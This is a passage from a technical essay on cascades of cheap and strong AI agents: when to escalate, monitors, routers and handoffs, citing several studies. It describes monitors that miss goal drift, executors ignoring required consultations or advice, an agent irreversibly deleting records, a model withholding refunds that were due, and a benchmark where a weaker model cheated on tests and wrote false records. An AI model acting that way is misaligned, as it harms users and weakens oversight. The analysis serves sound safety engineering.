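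Before each prediction, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on cases of that kind. They varied this stated accuracy to estimate the level at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call the implicit threshold. A model with a high threshold acts only when it is very likely to be right.

The thresholds ranged from 53% to more than 100%. Within families, the threshold rose from 56% for Qwen3.5-9B to 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, but fell from 91% for GPT-5-nano to 53% for the larger GPT-5-mini, which escalated less readily. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted line never fell to 50%, so they would usually escalate however accurate the prediction. A designer who replaces the cheap model with a larger one from the same family therefore can't assume that the escalation rate will stay about the same, or predict which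 way it will move.

An implicit threshold, like a fixed one, implies a cost for mistakes. If the human's answer is always right, a threshold of 56% makes sense when an error costs about 2.3 times as much as an escalation, and a threshold of 91% when it costs about 11 times as much. For the deletion in the database run, an error costs 200,000 times as much. The models in these trials weren't told what errors cost, so their thresholds show only their default behavior, but most agents aren't told either.

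As described earlier, Qwen3.5-9B barely responded to a stated price until it could also use extended thinking. For GPT-5-mini, the price alone raised the share of better choices from 64.7% to 75.8%, and adding more reasoning raised it to 87.1%. Extended thinking alone didn't improve Qwen's choices (61.9%, against 62.0% without it), because its predictions improved but it also escalated less. The runs with thinking used only 50 cases per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

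The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B remained nearly perfect on film preferences, which were not in its training data, and at cost ratios of up to 50. When the accuracy was not stated, its score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as escalating. These lower figures are a better guide to what an agent would do, because an agent handling a database query isn't told how likely it is to have misread it.

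### Mistakes that the cheap tier does not notice

All of these designs face the objection that a model unaware of its mistake has no reason to ask for help. In *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3 Flash could have stopped to check before it emptied the documents folder.

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence on this in *Ask Your Advisor*. They had Gemini 3 Flash do the work with Gemini 3.1 Pro available as an advisor, and compared four ways of deciding when to consult it. In the first, the agent decided. The second used fixed rules derived from Anthropic's recommendations, with calls at the start, at the end and when progress stalled. The third placed calls at random, and the fourth used a small controller trained on the outcomes of earlier runs. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded.

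| What decides when to consult | Software repair | Command-line work | Telecoms customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| The agent | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| Once, at the start | 24.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% |
| Chance | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| Fixed rules | 41.3% | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| Learned controller | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Strong model does everything | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

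When the agent decided for itself when to consult the advisor, it did so rarely and usually late. It made 0.41 calls per software task, 0.61 per command-line task and 0.48 per customer-service task, and between 64% and 77% of these calls came in the last third of the run. The fixed rules produced 2.75 calls per software task and the learned controller 2.78.

However, the agent's few calls seem to have been well timed. On software repair, it did about as well with 0.41 calls per task as with 2.53 calls at random moments. On customer service, the agent's own choices beat the fixed rules. This is what one would expect if the agent asks mostly when it needs help but has low recall, missing most of the occasions when it should ask. The test sets had only 40 or 50 tasks, each run three times, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. The agent may also have had less practice at asking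 than Claude models, which, according to Anthropic, call the advisor at the right times.

The remaining failures fit the objection well. Sowietzki and colleagues had a language model classify the failed runs by main cause, and checked a sample of its labels against human labels. On software repair, 86% of failures with no advisor were mainly due to the agent checking its work poorly. The share was still 83% when the agent could decide when to ask the advisor, but fell to 46% under the fixed rules, which required a call to the advisor before the agent submitted its work. An agent that wrongly judges its answer to be correct will submit it without asking for help, but it can still follow a rule that requires it to ask first.

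In *Ask Your Advisor*, a single consultation at the start added 6 points on software repair, where the fixed rules added 23, and nothing on customer service. When Gao and colleagues gave the large model only the planning and left the rest to the small one, accuracy was 24.6%, against 33.9% when the large model could return. Anthropic nevertheless tells executors that the first call is usually the most valuable. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic wants that call to come after some exploration, whereas the consultation in *Ask Your Advisor* came before the agent had done anything.

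### A checkpoint before the first change

The executor can also call the stronger model based on the type of action, which is easier for it to recognise than its own errors. For example, it can identify that a SQL command deletes rows even if it can't tell whether the command is wrong.

An Anthropic prompt for Haiku on coding work includes a "hard rule" that the executor must call the advisor before it first writes a file, edits one or runs a command that changes the state of the system. Anthropic calls this "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment" and applies it even to one-line edits. It is the only trigger in the tool's documentation that depends, at least roughly, on what an action does rather than on how the work is going.

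A close variant of the prompt raised Haiku's pass rate on an internal coding benchmark by about 7.5 points over the built-in default, but lowered the score on a 1,266-question browsing benchmark by about 4 points. On Opus, a variant with the same rule added 7 to 10 points on tasks where Opus had consulted too rarely, but it also led Opus to consult on tasks whose first action needed no planning. Overall performance on a mixed workload was roughly unchanged, and Anthropic advises against using the variant with Opus by default.

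It isn't clear how much of this is due to the hard rule. Anthropic compared Haiku's whole prompt with the default, and the prompt also tells the executor to ask before settling on an interpretation, when stuck and before finishing. The browsing loss probably comes from those parts, because a web search changes little and should seldom trigger a rule about changes. The size of that loss is also uncertain, since 4 points is about twice the standard error of the difference if each question had one attempt. The coding gain is close to the 7 points Haiku gained from a one-line reminder that mentioned no type of action. Haiku may therefore benefit mainly from simply asking early, though the two tests may have used different tasks.

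Anthropic also changed the wording after the measurement, to exempt read-only commands such as those that list or search files. With the earlier wording, Haiku may have consulted the advisor before some harmless lookups. The exemption looks like an improvement, but the published figures don't cover it.

In the database run, the rule would be satisfied too soon, because it covers only the first change. Suppose the first of the five small edits comes at step 15. Once the executor has consulted the advisor and made that edit, it can run the deletion at step 31 without asking again, and the advisor never sees the truncated query from step 22. Even a call at the beginning of the run would count, since the rule can be met by a call at any earlier step.

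A stricter rule would require a new call before each irreversible action. The consultation would then happen at step 31, when the transcript already contains everything the decision to delete is based on. At the 5 cents per call assumed earlier, this rule would add 5 cents to the run, while consulting before every change would add 30 cents. Anthropic's tests don't show how well such a rule would work, because they measured whether the executor completed its tasks, not whether the consultations prevented damage.

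*Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) lists mandatory procedures among the habits that waste tokens on newer models, along with instructions to verify everything twice. Martin planted six such faults, one at a time, in a customer support prompt. With Opus 5.5, cleaning up the prompts cut costs by 9% and raised accuracy by about 2 points. One fault was a pair of contradictory rules, to refund whatever the policy allowed and never to refund without escalating. Given these rules, Opus 5.5 withheld four refunds that were due while it asked the customers to confirm.

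This is a better reason to keep a checkpoint narrow than to do without one. Verifying every ticket twice is expensive because there are so many tickets. Irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, so a rule confined to them would rarely apply. The contradiction is harder to avoid, since a company that wants to save money may well tell the executor to consult the advisor only when uncertain. An executor that is confident about the deletion then has one instruction to ask and another not to. Anthropic warns that such wording conflicts with its reminder in the same way.

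An executor that is required to consult the advisor can still ignore the advice. For example, it can delete the accounts listed as unused even after the advisor warns that the list is based on incomplete data. Under the learned controller, failing to act on relevant advice was the most common remaining failure on software repair, accounting for 58% of failures. In customer service, this happened in fewer than 7% of cases.

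The executor can ignore the rule too, since it is only an instruction in a prompt. Anthropic's interface has a setting that forces a call to the advisor on a particular request, but several recent executors, including Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, reject it. The company could enforce the rule in its own software that carries out the agent's database commands. The software could block an irreversible command the first time the executor issues it, and run it only if the executor calls the advisor and then issues it again. It would also have to keep the command blocked if the call failed, because the advisor tool by default lets the executor continue without advice.

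## Watching the cheap model from outside

A cascade can have a separate component, rather than the cheap model, decide when to escalate. This component can be far smaller than either model, and designers can train it on past runs. It has to infer trouble from the cheap model's output, such as its text, its proposed commands and the probabilities it gave to each word.

### Two monitors for a computer-use agent

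Wei and colleagues built their cascade for agents that click and type in ordinary software. After every step, two monitors each produce a score between 0 and 1. Both monitors are versions of ModernBERT-base, a text classifier with 149 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of an 8-billion-parameter agent.

The Stuck Monitor estimates whether the agent has stopped making progress. Its input is the current step and up to five earlier ones, each consisting of the agent's short rationale and the action it chose. The Milestone Monitor estimates whether the agent has just reached a meaningful checkpoint. It also receives the task description, because whether a series of clicks counts as progress depends on the task. Neither monitor takes the screen as input, which keeps their compute low enough to run them at every step.

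So the monitors still depend on the cheap model's own account of its work, which is sometimes enough. In one spreadsheet run, the agent wrote at five steps in a row that it had been clicking on cell A4 without success, yet it kept clicking on A4 and A5. A monitor can act on an accurate description like that. It is harder for a monitor to detect that an agent has drifted from the user's goal, because the agent's rationales describe steady progress.

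To get training labels, Wei and colleagues collected 300 runs and had GPT-5.2 review each one five times. They labelled a step stuck if at least three of the five passes marked it as stuck, and not stuck if none did. They dropped steps that only one or two passes marked, and labelled milestones the same way. The labels record GPT-5.2's judgments of the runs, not whether a run failed or whether the large model would have done better.

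When the stuck score reaches its threshold, the large model chooses each action until the score falls below it. When the milestone score reaches a separate threshold, a large model compares screenshots from before and after the latest stretch of work. It judges whether the work is moving towards the goal and whether the screen shows what the user wanted. If either answer is no, the large model takes over. Wei and colleagues present the thresholds as settings for trading success against cost but give no values, so another team would have to tune its own.

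### What the monitors recovered

Wei and colleagues tested the cascade on OSWorld, a set of tasks in desktop applications, and WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. The table gives six of their eight pairings.

| Benchmark and models | Success, small alone | Success, large alone | Success, cascade | Cost per task, large alone | Cost per task, cascade | Steps taken by large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
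| OSWorld: EvoCUA-8B, Kimi K2.5 | 43.3% | 60.1% | 58.2% | $0.132 | $0.051 | 40.5% |
| OSWorld: Qwen3-VL-8B, Kimi K2.5 | 30.8% | 60.1% | 59.3% | $0.132 | $0.078 | 62.6% |
| OSWorld: EvoCUA-8B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.3% | 58.1% | 55.4% | $0.881 | $0.224 | 39.4% |
| WebArena: AgentTrek-32B, GPT-5.2 | 30.3% | 60.1% | 58.8% | $0.335 | $0.208 | 56.3% |
| WebArena: gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5.2 | 37.6% | 60.1% | 57.8% | $0.335 | $0.211 | 66.9% |
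| WebArena: gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5 mini | 37.6% | 55.0% | 51.3% | $0.053 | $0.027 | 69.4% |

The best case is in the first row, where the cascade of EvoCUA-8B and Kimi K2.5 closed almost nine tenths of the gap between the two models for 39% of Kimi's price. In about half of the tasks, the cascade never called Kimi to choose an action.

The 74.6% saving, the largest that Wei and colleagues report, comes from the cascade in the third row. But Kimi K2.5 alone succeeded more often than this cascade and cost $0.132 per task, against $0.224. A company paying for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have saved more by switching to Kimi than by adding a small model and two monitors.

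On WebArena, the large model took between 56% and 69% of the steps. Savings with GPT-5.2 were below 40%. GPT-5 mini alone reached 55.0% for about 5 cents, and the best cascade reached 58.8% for about 21 cents. Whether the extra 3.8 points justify about four times the price depends on how much a failed task costs.

Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the monitors with a large-model check every three, five or seven steps, and reported the best of the three intervals. On OSWorld, the fixed checks reached 55.1% at 7 cents per task, against 58.2% at 5 cents with the monitors. On WebArena, they reached 52.5% at 24 cents, against 58.8% at 21 cents. WebArena runs last only about ten steps, so a check at a fixed interval can easily miss the moment it would help. The fixed checks replaced both monitors at once, though, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of well-timed milestones from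 that of detecting loops.

### How accurate the monitors are

On runs held back from training, the Stuck Monitor had an F1 score of 91.5% and the Milestone Monitor 62.0%. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of real cases caught. The Stuck Monitor had 91.0% precision and 92.0% recall. The Milestone Monitor had 59.4% precision and 64.9% recall, so it missed about a third of the milestones, and about four in ten of its checks came at steps that GPT-5.2 had not marked as milestones.

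The monitors' accuracy scores, 93.9% and 94.1%, don't reflect this difference. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 36% of the test steps were stuck but only about 7% were milestones. A monitor that never reported a milestone would therefore have been right about 93% of the time.

GPT-5.2 itself labelled milestones less consistently than stuck steps. When Wei and colleagues compared its separate labelling runs, the F1 score was 77.1% for milestones and 92.7% for stuck steps. The Stuck Monitor thus nearly matches its teacher's consistency, while the Milestone Monitor is further from it. Both monitors probably perform worse in use than on the test data, because Wei and colleagues chose the final version of each by its score on that same data. The test data also seems to leave out the steps that GPT-5.2 labelled inconsistently.

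A run can still succeed after a missed milestone, because the next check covers everything since the last verified one. In an experiment that switched off one monitor at a time, each monitor alone improved success on both benchmarks, and using both worked best. Agents that tended to loop gained more from the Stuck Monitor. gpt-oss-20b, which repeats itself less but drifts from the task more often, gained more from milestone checks.

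### Scoring an action before it runs

Hemadri and colleagues place the check between choosing an action and carrying it out, before the action can change anything in the outside world. Their small model drafts five candidate actions, and a program called the verifier scores each from 0 to 1. The best-scoring draft becomes the proposal. A router then estimates the risk of continuing with the small model. If the risk reaches the threshold and the budget for large-model calls hasn't run out, the large model writes its own action; otherwise, the proposal runs.

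The router bases its estimate on 15 numbers. Some measure how unsure the small model was as it wrote each word, and others measure how closely the five drafts agree. Five more summarise the verifier's scores, including the best, the worst and the spread. The rest describe how far the run has got and how much text has built up. The router has about 10,000 parameters and takes about 25 seconds to train on an ordinary processor.

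The verifier is a set of handwritten rules, different for each benchmark. For Python problems, it runs the drafted code on a quick test in an isolated process. For household tasks in a text game, it checks whether the last action worked, whether the new one mentions objects from the goal and whether the agent is repeating itself. For command-line work, it searches earlier terminal output, without running anything, for phrases such as "command not found" and adds a base score for the type of command.

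These rules differ greatly in quality. Given a randomly chosen successful run and a randomly chosen failed one, the verifier gives the successful run the higher average score about 86% of the time for Python and 78% for the household game. For command-line work it does so 51% of the time, barely better than chance. The Python verifier has the advantage of seeing what the proposed code does. A company could get similar information for the database agent by running the deletion inside a transaction, counting the affected rows and rolling it back.

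### Training the router on failures

The router learns from runs in which the small model worked alone. Every step of a failed run is labeled "risky", so if a run goes wrong at step 30, the 29 steps before the mistake get the label too. This rule labeled 8% of steps risky in the Python problems, 35% in the household game and 44% in the command-line tasks, though most of those steps were probably fine.

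To make the router's output usable as a probability, Hemadri and colleagues include the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the prediction and what happened. Suppose that one in ten runs fails from a certain kind of situation. A router that predicts 10% has an average loss of

$$0.1 \times (0.1 - 1)^2 + 0.9 \times (0.1 - 0)^2 = 0.09$$

while one that predicts 50% has a loss of 0.25. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true frequency, so training pushes the router towards calibrated estimates.

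Training does little to correct the router's predictions when the risks are small. If the true risk is 10%, a router that predicts 1% has an expected loss of 0.098, hardly worse than the 0.09 for a correct prediction, although it understates the risk tenfold. The extra loss is the square of the gap between the predicted and true probabilities, so it is less than 0.0001 if the true risk is 1% and the router predicts 0.1%. That gap matters a great deal when the step is a $10,000 deletion.

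Hemadri and colleagues also add a penalty on the worst cases, using a measure from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR). They replay tasks with disturbances, such as tools that fail or results with missing lines, and limit the average loss over the worst fifth of the cases. Suppose one router has losses of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.30 on five disturbed versions of a task, and another has a loss of 0.09 on all five. The first has a slightly better average, 0.08, but its loss on the worst fifth is 0.30. If the limit is 0.10, only the second router is acceptable, and training raises the penalty on the first until it changes.

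Loosening this limit from 0.10 to 0.15 lowered the escalation rate from 27% to 21% of steps and the success rate from 97.8% to 95.3% over the three benchmarks combined. These combined figures don't fit the separate ones well, so their direction is more informative than their size. "Worst" here means worst for the training loss, which penalizes all failed runs equally.

### What the router achieved, and on what evidence

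The table shows the share of runs that succeeded and, in brackets, the escalation rate, both averaged over four small models. The household game is ALFWorld, and the command-line tasks come from Terminal-Bench.

| What decides when to escalate | Python problems | Household game | Command-line work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 91.9% (0%) | 64.6% (0%) | 81.1% (0%) |
| Small model's uncertainty about its words | 92.9% (0.8%) | 64.6% (0.0%) | 87.4% (4.1%) |
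| Fixed rules based on the verifier | 97.4% (26.6%) | 98.4% (99.9%) | 95.0% (66.0%) |
| Learned router | 94.3% (0.6%) | 98.2% (41.7%) | 93.3% (33.9%) |
| Large model alone | 98.8% (100%) | 98.7% (100%) | 98.1% (100%) |

The household game provides the best evidence for looking beyond the small model's own uncertainty. A threshold on word-level uncertainty never triggered an escalation there, although more than a third of the runs failed. The models were apparently confident but wrong because the game had hidden or garbled something they needed. The fixed rules escalated almost every step. The learned router came within half a point of the large model while escalating 42% of steps.

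On Python problems, the router was cheap but recovered only 2.4 of a possible 6.9 points. The fixed rules recovered 5.5 points by escalating about a quarter of the steps. Either could be the better choice, depending on how serious a failure is.

Results for command-line work varied widely between small models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the router escalated 16% of steps and 95.7% of runs succeeded. With Llama 3.1 8B, it had to escalate 67% to reach about the same success rate. With Qwen2.5-14B, it escalated 13% and 89.2% of runs succeeded. The router's risk estimates on these tasks were off by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 5 in the household game. An error of 16 points is far too large for a step where the threshold is half a percent.

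The cascade probably didn't run on these tasks. Hemadri and colleagues describe a live procedure and mention charges for escalation calls, but their list of computing resources includes an "offline evaluation" that takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor. The small models needed hours on a graphics processor just to draft and score candidate actions, so they can't have run the test tasks in under a minute.

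The success rates on command-line work also look too high for live runs. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters supposedly completed 81% of the tasks alone, whereas the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 51.3% of the command-line tasks in *Ask Your Advisor*.

If the evaluation replayed logged runs, the success rates are estimates, because a log of the small model's run can't show what would have happened if the large model had chosen the action at step 7. The comparison is still evidence of which router finds the failing runs with fewer escalations, but the claim that escalation then rescues those runs needs a live test. The command-line results also come from only about 14 test tasks, each run many times.

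### Rewriting a bad step

Monitoring is easier in TRIM, because the cascade can discard a bad step of a mathematical solution and have it rewritten. Kapoor and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B as the small model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the large one, and treated each paragraph as a step. A process reward model, trained to judge intermediate steps of reasoning, estimates the probability that the latest paragraph is correct. In the simplest version, Claude rewrites the paragraph if the estimate falls below a threshold.

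Kapoor and colleagues measured how much the large model had to write for the pair to close 95% of the accuracy gap between the two models. The table gives this as a share of what the large model writes when it solves every problem alone. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and AIME is a harder American competition.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Best method that decides once per problem | 54% | 81% |
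| Threshold on the latest step's score | 25% | 43% |
| Policy trained by trial and error | 17% | 38% |
| Planner that treats the scores as unreliable | 18% | 28% |

The planner distinguishes between solutions that are correct so far, solutions where only the latest step is wrong, and solutions that went wrong earlier. A rewrite helps only in the second case. If the mistake came earlier, the large model has to build on it and will probably fail too. In terms of the earlier inequality, $p$ is high but so is $q$, so escalation doesn't help. A simple threshold on the latest score can't distinguish these cases.

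Most of the problems that the small model solved only with the large model's help needed one to three rewrites, and often one was enough. When Kapoor and colleagues let the large model finish the solution after the first alarm, the share it wrote rose from 25% to 39% on MATH-500 and from 43% to 68% on AIME.

The method needs a good scoring model. Kapoor and colleagues degraded the scores by formatting the scorer's input incorrectly. On a third set of problems, the simple threshold then needed 83% of the large model's tokens, up from 47%. A trained policy needed 45%, because it had learned from equally bad scores how much weight to give them.

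The savings calculation also counts only what the large model writes. It leaves out what that model reads and the computation used by the scorer, which has 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the small model it checks. No such scorer was available for science questions, so the large model graded every step itself.

An agent's cascade can rewrite a proposed action in this way, but not one that has already run. Hemadri and colleagues replace proposed actions before they run. Reads are an exception because the agent can repeat them. For a reversible edit, the cascade would have to undo the change as well as rewrite the step.

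### Finding the steps where the stronger model matters

None of the training labels so far record whether the strong tier would have changed the outcome. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Mixed-Precision Routing for Efficient Multi-Step LLM Interaction*, measure this directly. Their two tiers are the same model at different numerical precision. The strong version stores its weights, the numbers learned in training, in up to 16 bits each. The fast version gains its speed by rounding them to 3 bits, which also makes it less accurate.

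To label a step, they have both versions choose an action from the same situation. If the actions differ, they run the task to the end from each action, with the same router making all later choices. They call the step critical if only the run that began with the strong version's action succeeds. In one run of a science game, the agent had to go through the stages of an animal's life. At step 8, the 3-bit version skipped the adult stage and failed the task at once, while a 4-bit version named that stage and succeeded two steps later.

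On 540 training games of ALFWorld, the two versions chose different actions at 15% of steps, and about 7% of those differences turned a success into a failure, so only about 1% of all steps were critical. Hemadri and colleagues labelled 35% of steps in the same game as risky. They used different models and added disturbances, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the difference must come from labelling whole runs, since most steps in a failed run don't cause the failure.

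The router of Li and colleagues multiplies two estimates:

$$P(\text{critical}) = P(\text{actions differ}) \times P(\text{critical} \mid \text{actions differ})$$

This is close to the $p - q$ of the earlier inequality, where an error now means that the whole run fails. Getting the exact difference would also require subtracting the steps where the cheap version's action succeeds and the strong version's fails.

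Both factors matter. A router that predicted only whether the actions would differ sped up writing by at most 1.28 times, because it used the strong version for harmless disagreements. With both factors, the speed-up was 1.71 times and 86.9% of the test games succeeded, compared with 87.2% for the full-precision model alone, a difference of one game out of 274. Using the 3-bit version at random for a similar share of the writing gave a success rate of 78.8%.

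A simple rule came close in this game. Running the first two steps at full precision and the rest at 3 bits gave 85.0%, since two thirds of the critical steps fall at the very start. In ScienceWorld the critical steps come later, and the same rule left 89% of them to the 3-bit version, while the router left 14% with the same budget. The router's figure comes from 80 critical steps in training games, each scored by a version of the router not trained on the game it came from.

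Switching also takes less than a millisecond, because both versions share the stored processing of the transcript. A separate model would have to re-read about 2,000 tokens, which took 218 to 324 milliseconds. The disadvantage is that the two tiers have the same knowledge. If both would treat the truncated query at step 22 as complete, their actions agree and the step can't count as critical.

The labelling method would work with two different models, and it seems to be the best available way to get the missing $q$. But it requires restoring a situation exactly and playing it out twice. This is easy in a game, and a company could do it on a copy of its database, though not with emails to real customers.

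### Before or after the action

A check can fall at three points in a step, and each leaves different options for the deletion at step 31.

| When the check happens | Designs | What it can examine | What it can do at step 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cheap tier writes anything | *AgentRouter*, Li and colleagues | The transcript so far | Give the step to the strong tier, if it can tell that a deletion is coming |
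| After the proposal, before it runs | Hemadri and colleagues | The transcript and the exact command | Replace the command |
| After the action has run | Wei and colleagues | The command and, at milestones, the new screen | Take over from step 32 |

*AgentRouter* classifies a step before any model call, so it never generates a draft only to discard it, but the check has no command to examine. By step 31 the transcript may make the deletion predictable, because the agent has just compiled a list of accounts to drop. If an agent decides on the spot to empty a table, the transcript contains no such sign beforehand.

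The monitors of Wei and colleagues score step 31 too late to stop it, but an earlier check might prevent it. If a monitor detects a milestone when the agent finishes the list of accounts at step 30, the large model would review the work since the last checkpoint while the records still exist. However, that monitor misses about a third of milestones, and the large model would also have to notice that rows are absent from a screenshot.

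Part of this delay is avoidable. The Stuck Monitor takes rationales and actions as input, and the agent writes both before it clicks. The cascade could compute the same score before executing the action and hand that step, rather than the next one, to the large model. This would waste one draft from the small model per escalation. The milestone check has to wait until after the action because it uses the new screen.

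A check before execution loses little information compared with a check afterward. It lacks the result of the proposed action, but it can use the result of every earlier one. At step 23, it has the truncated output from step 22, just as a check after step 22 would. It adds delay, because the action has to wait for the score. In Hemadri and colleagues' design, it also adds four drafts at every step. Their experiments set the cost of a large-model call at 50 times that of a small-model call, so if each draft costs as much as a small-model call, all five drafts together cost a tenth as much as an escalation.

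The router may not intervene even at the right moment. If asked for five drafts of step 31, the small model would probably write nearly the same one-line command each time, with little uncertainty about any word, and none of the 15 numbers measures what the command would do. The software block on irreversible commands described earlier could run at the same point and hold the deletion regardless of its risk score.

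## Passing a step to the stronger model and back

Suppose the cascade holds the deletion at step 31 and calls the strong tier. The strong tier took none of the first 30 steps, so it can judge the deletion only from what the cascade passes to it. Its answer then has to reach the cheap tier or the database in a form that changes what happens next. Both transfers can lose information, and on a long run the transfer to the strong tier can cost far more than the 5 cents assumed so far.

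### What each kind of handoff carries

When the large model takes over, Wei and colleagues' system rewrites the small model's recent rationales and actions in the large model's response format, so that the large model can continue from the current screen as if it had written them.

For a milestone check, the same cascade sends the large model a packet containing the task, the rationales and actions since the last checkpoint that passed, a screenshot from that checkpoint, and a current screenshot. The packet doesn't name the milestone, so the large model must infer what the agent was trying to achieve. It returns that inference, a true-or-false verdict, and a reason. If the verdict is true, the current screenshot becomes the starting point of the next packet.

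The advisor tool sends much more. Anthropic's servers quote the whole transcript to the advisor, including the developer's standing instructions, the tool definitions, every earlier message and tool result, and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn. The servers ignore anything the executor puts in the call, but the executor can still include a question in its message just before the call, since that text is part of the transcript. The executor receives only the advice, without the advisor's thinking, which typically makes up more than half of the advisor's output.

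In the deletion example, the advisor receives the truncated result from step 22 but can't rerun the query because it has no tools. A strong tier that takes over can rerun it, but has no reason to if it received only the last few steps. If a milestone check passed at step 25, the next packet leaves out step 22.

### Information that stays behind

Some of a model's reasoning never appears in the transcript. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *New Model, Old Habits* that the standard interfaces of current Claude, GPT and Gemini models don't expose the raw reasoning. To measure the effect of losing it, they used open-weight models, whose reasoning anyone can read. Their agents worked through series of linked tasks in shopping, travel planning and web search. One model did the first part of a series, and another inherited its history and did the rest. The table gives the average share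 of the second model's tasks that succeeded.

| Switch | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summary of each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak to strong: Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Weak to strong: Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6% | 38.2% | 43.8% |
| Strong to weak: Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6% | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| Strong to weak: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2% | 15.1% | 16.9% |

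Losing the strong model's reasoning roughly halved the weak model's score, while losing the weak model's reasoning made almost no difference to the strong model. These experiments switched models only between tasks. If the same holds within a single task, hidden reasoning is a small problem when a step passes to the stronger model and a serious one when control returns to the weaker model. It is unclear whether the weak model's score dropped because it lost the strong model's reasoning as an example to follow or because it lost the notes and intermediate results in that reasoning.

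The result gives some reason to worry that discarding the advisor's thinking loses something important. But the advisor writes its advice for the executor, so the advice may already contain whatever matters. Neither Anthropic's figures nor this experiment settles whether anything important is lost.

Windows and summaries can also cut observations, such as the output of a query. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured what a second agent loses when it inherits half-finished work without its history. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 software tasks and had another agent continue from the same files. When the second agent was a copy of the same model, adding the first agent's full log cut the median run from 99 events (actions and tool results) to 41 and raised the share of tasks solved from 46.4% to 52.5%. For Devstral, a different model of similar size, the share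 rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. Written notes provided part of the log's benefit, but for two of the three successors their effect on the share solved was small enough to be chance.

The second agent needed the most work when the first had just changed the code after a failed test. The files showed the change but not which test had failed or why. Similarly, the customer database doesn't record that the query at step 22 returned too few rows.

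Differences in tool format may also cause a loss. *Model Routing Enters Agent Sessions*, an article on engineering such switches, warns that a history may contain tool calls in a syntax that the new model can't parse. This claim, too, is argued but not demonstrated. Both Wei and colleagues and the largest experiments on switching convert the history before passing it on, so their results don't show how much damage an unconverted history would do.

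### Inheriting the weaker model's approach

Passing on the complete transcript can also do harm. The best evidence is in *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), which reports 58,000 attempts at the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. It paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The weaker model started each task, and after a set number of steps the stronger one took over for the rest of it. The stronger model always received the edited files, but the amount of the transcript it received varied. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the cost per task, averaged over seven switching points.

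| What the strong model receives | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone, no switch | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Files and full transcript | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Files and the weak model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Files and its own summary of the transcript | 69.6% | $0.98 | 68.8% | $0.43 |
| Files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
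| Nothing, after discarding the weak model's work | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |
| Strong model alone from the start | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |

With the full transcript, the strong model closed less than half of the gap between the two models. Without the transcript, it closed 64% of the gap for Claude and 84% for GPT. For the Claude pair, throwing away everything that Haiku had done and starting again with Opus solved 10 points more tasks than continuing did, at little more than half the price. (Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart figures from the single-model runs instead of running them separately.)

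The strong model evidently can't ignore the unhelpful parts of the transcript. If it could, it should do at least as well with the transcript as with the files, since the transcript contains everything in the files and more. Telling the strong model that a different model had done the earlier work raised the Claude score only from 69.3% to 70.5%.

One explanation, from Choi and colleagues' experiments, is that models pick up habits from the history they inherit. Working from its own history, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned verification and the shopping budget more often than the 4-billion-parameter version did. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it mentioned them barely more often than the smaller model. Strong models did worse with a weak model's history even when the two histories had the same successes and failures, so inheriting more failures doesn't fully explain the effect. Mentioning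 verification less is a bad habit to inherit just before a deletion, when the cascade calls the strong tier mainly for its checking.

A strong model may also stick to the answers it inherits even when the evidence against them is in view. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, paired nine models in every combination and had the second model write only the last reply of a conversation. In one test, the models answered a series of questions about a passage that stayed in view throughout. The second model sometimes kept to the first model's answers instead of going back to the passage. The effects were modest, at most about 4 points either way on a 100-point scale, and most pairings showed no effect distinguishable from chance.

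On a test of following accumulated instructions, the effects ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 13. The largest gains came when a better model wrote the early replies for GPT-5-nano. Some of that gain may not come from the early replies influencing GPT-5-nano, because the score depended partly on how well the first model had followed the early instructions.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what happens when a model inherits harmful work. In one part of the benchmark, a model takes over a session in which a weaker model has cheated on tests or written a false record, and must find and repair the problem. The average pass rate of five leading models fell from 97% to 81%. Individual scores ranged from 98% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5, so a company can't assume that a model with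 high general ability will inspect what it inherits. Each model attempted at most 30 such tasks at its lightest reasoning setting, and more reasoning might help.

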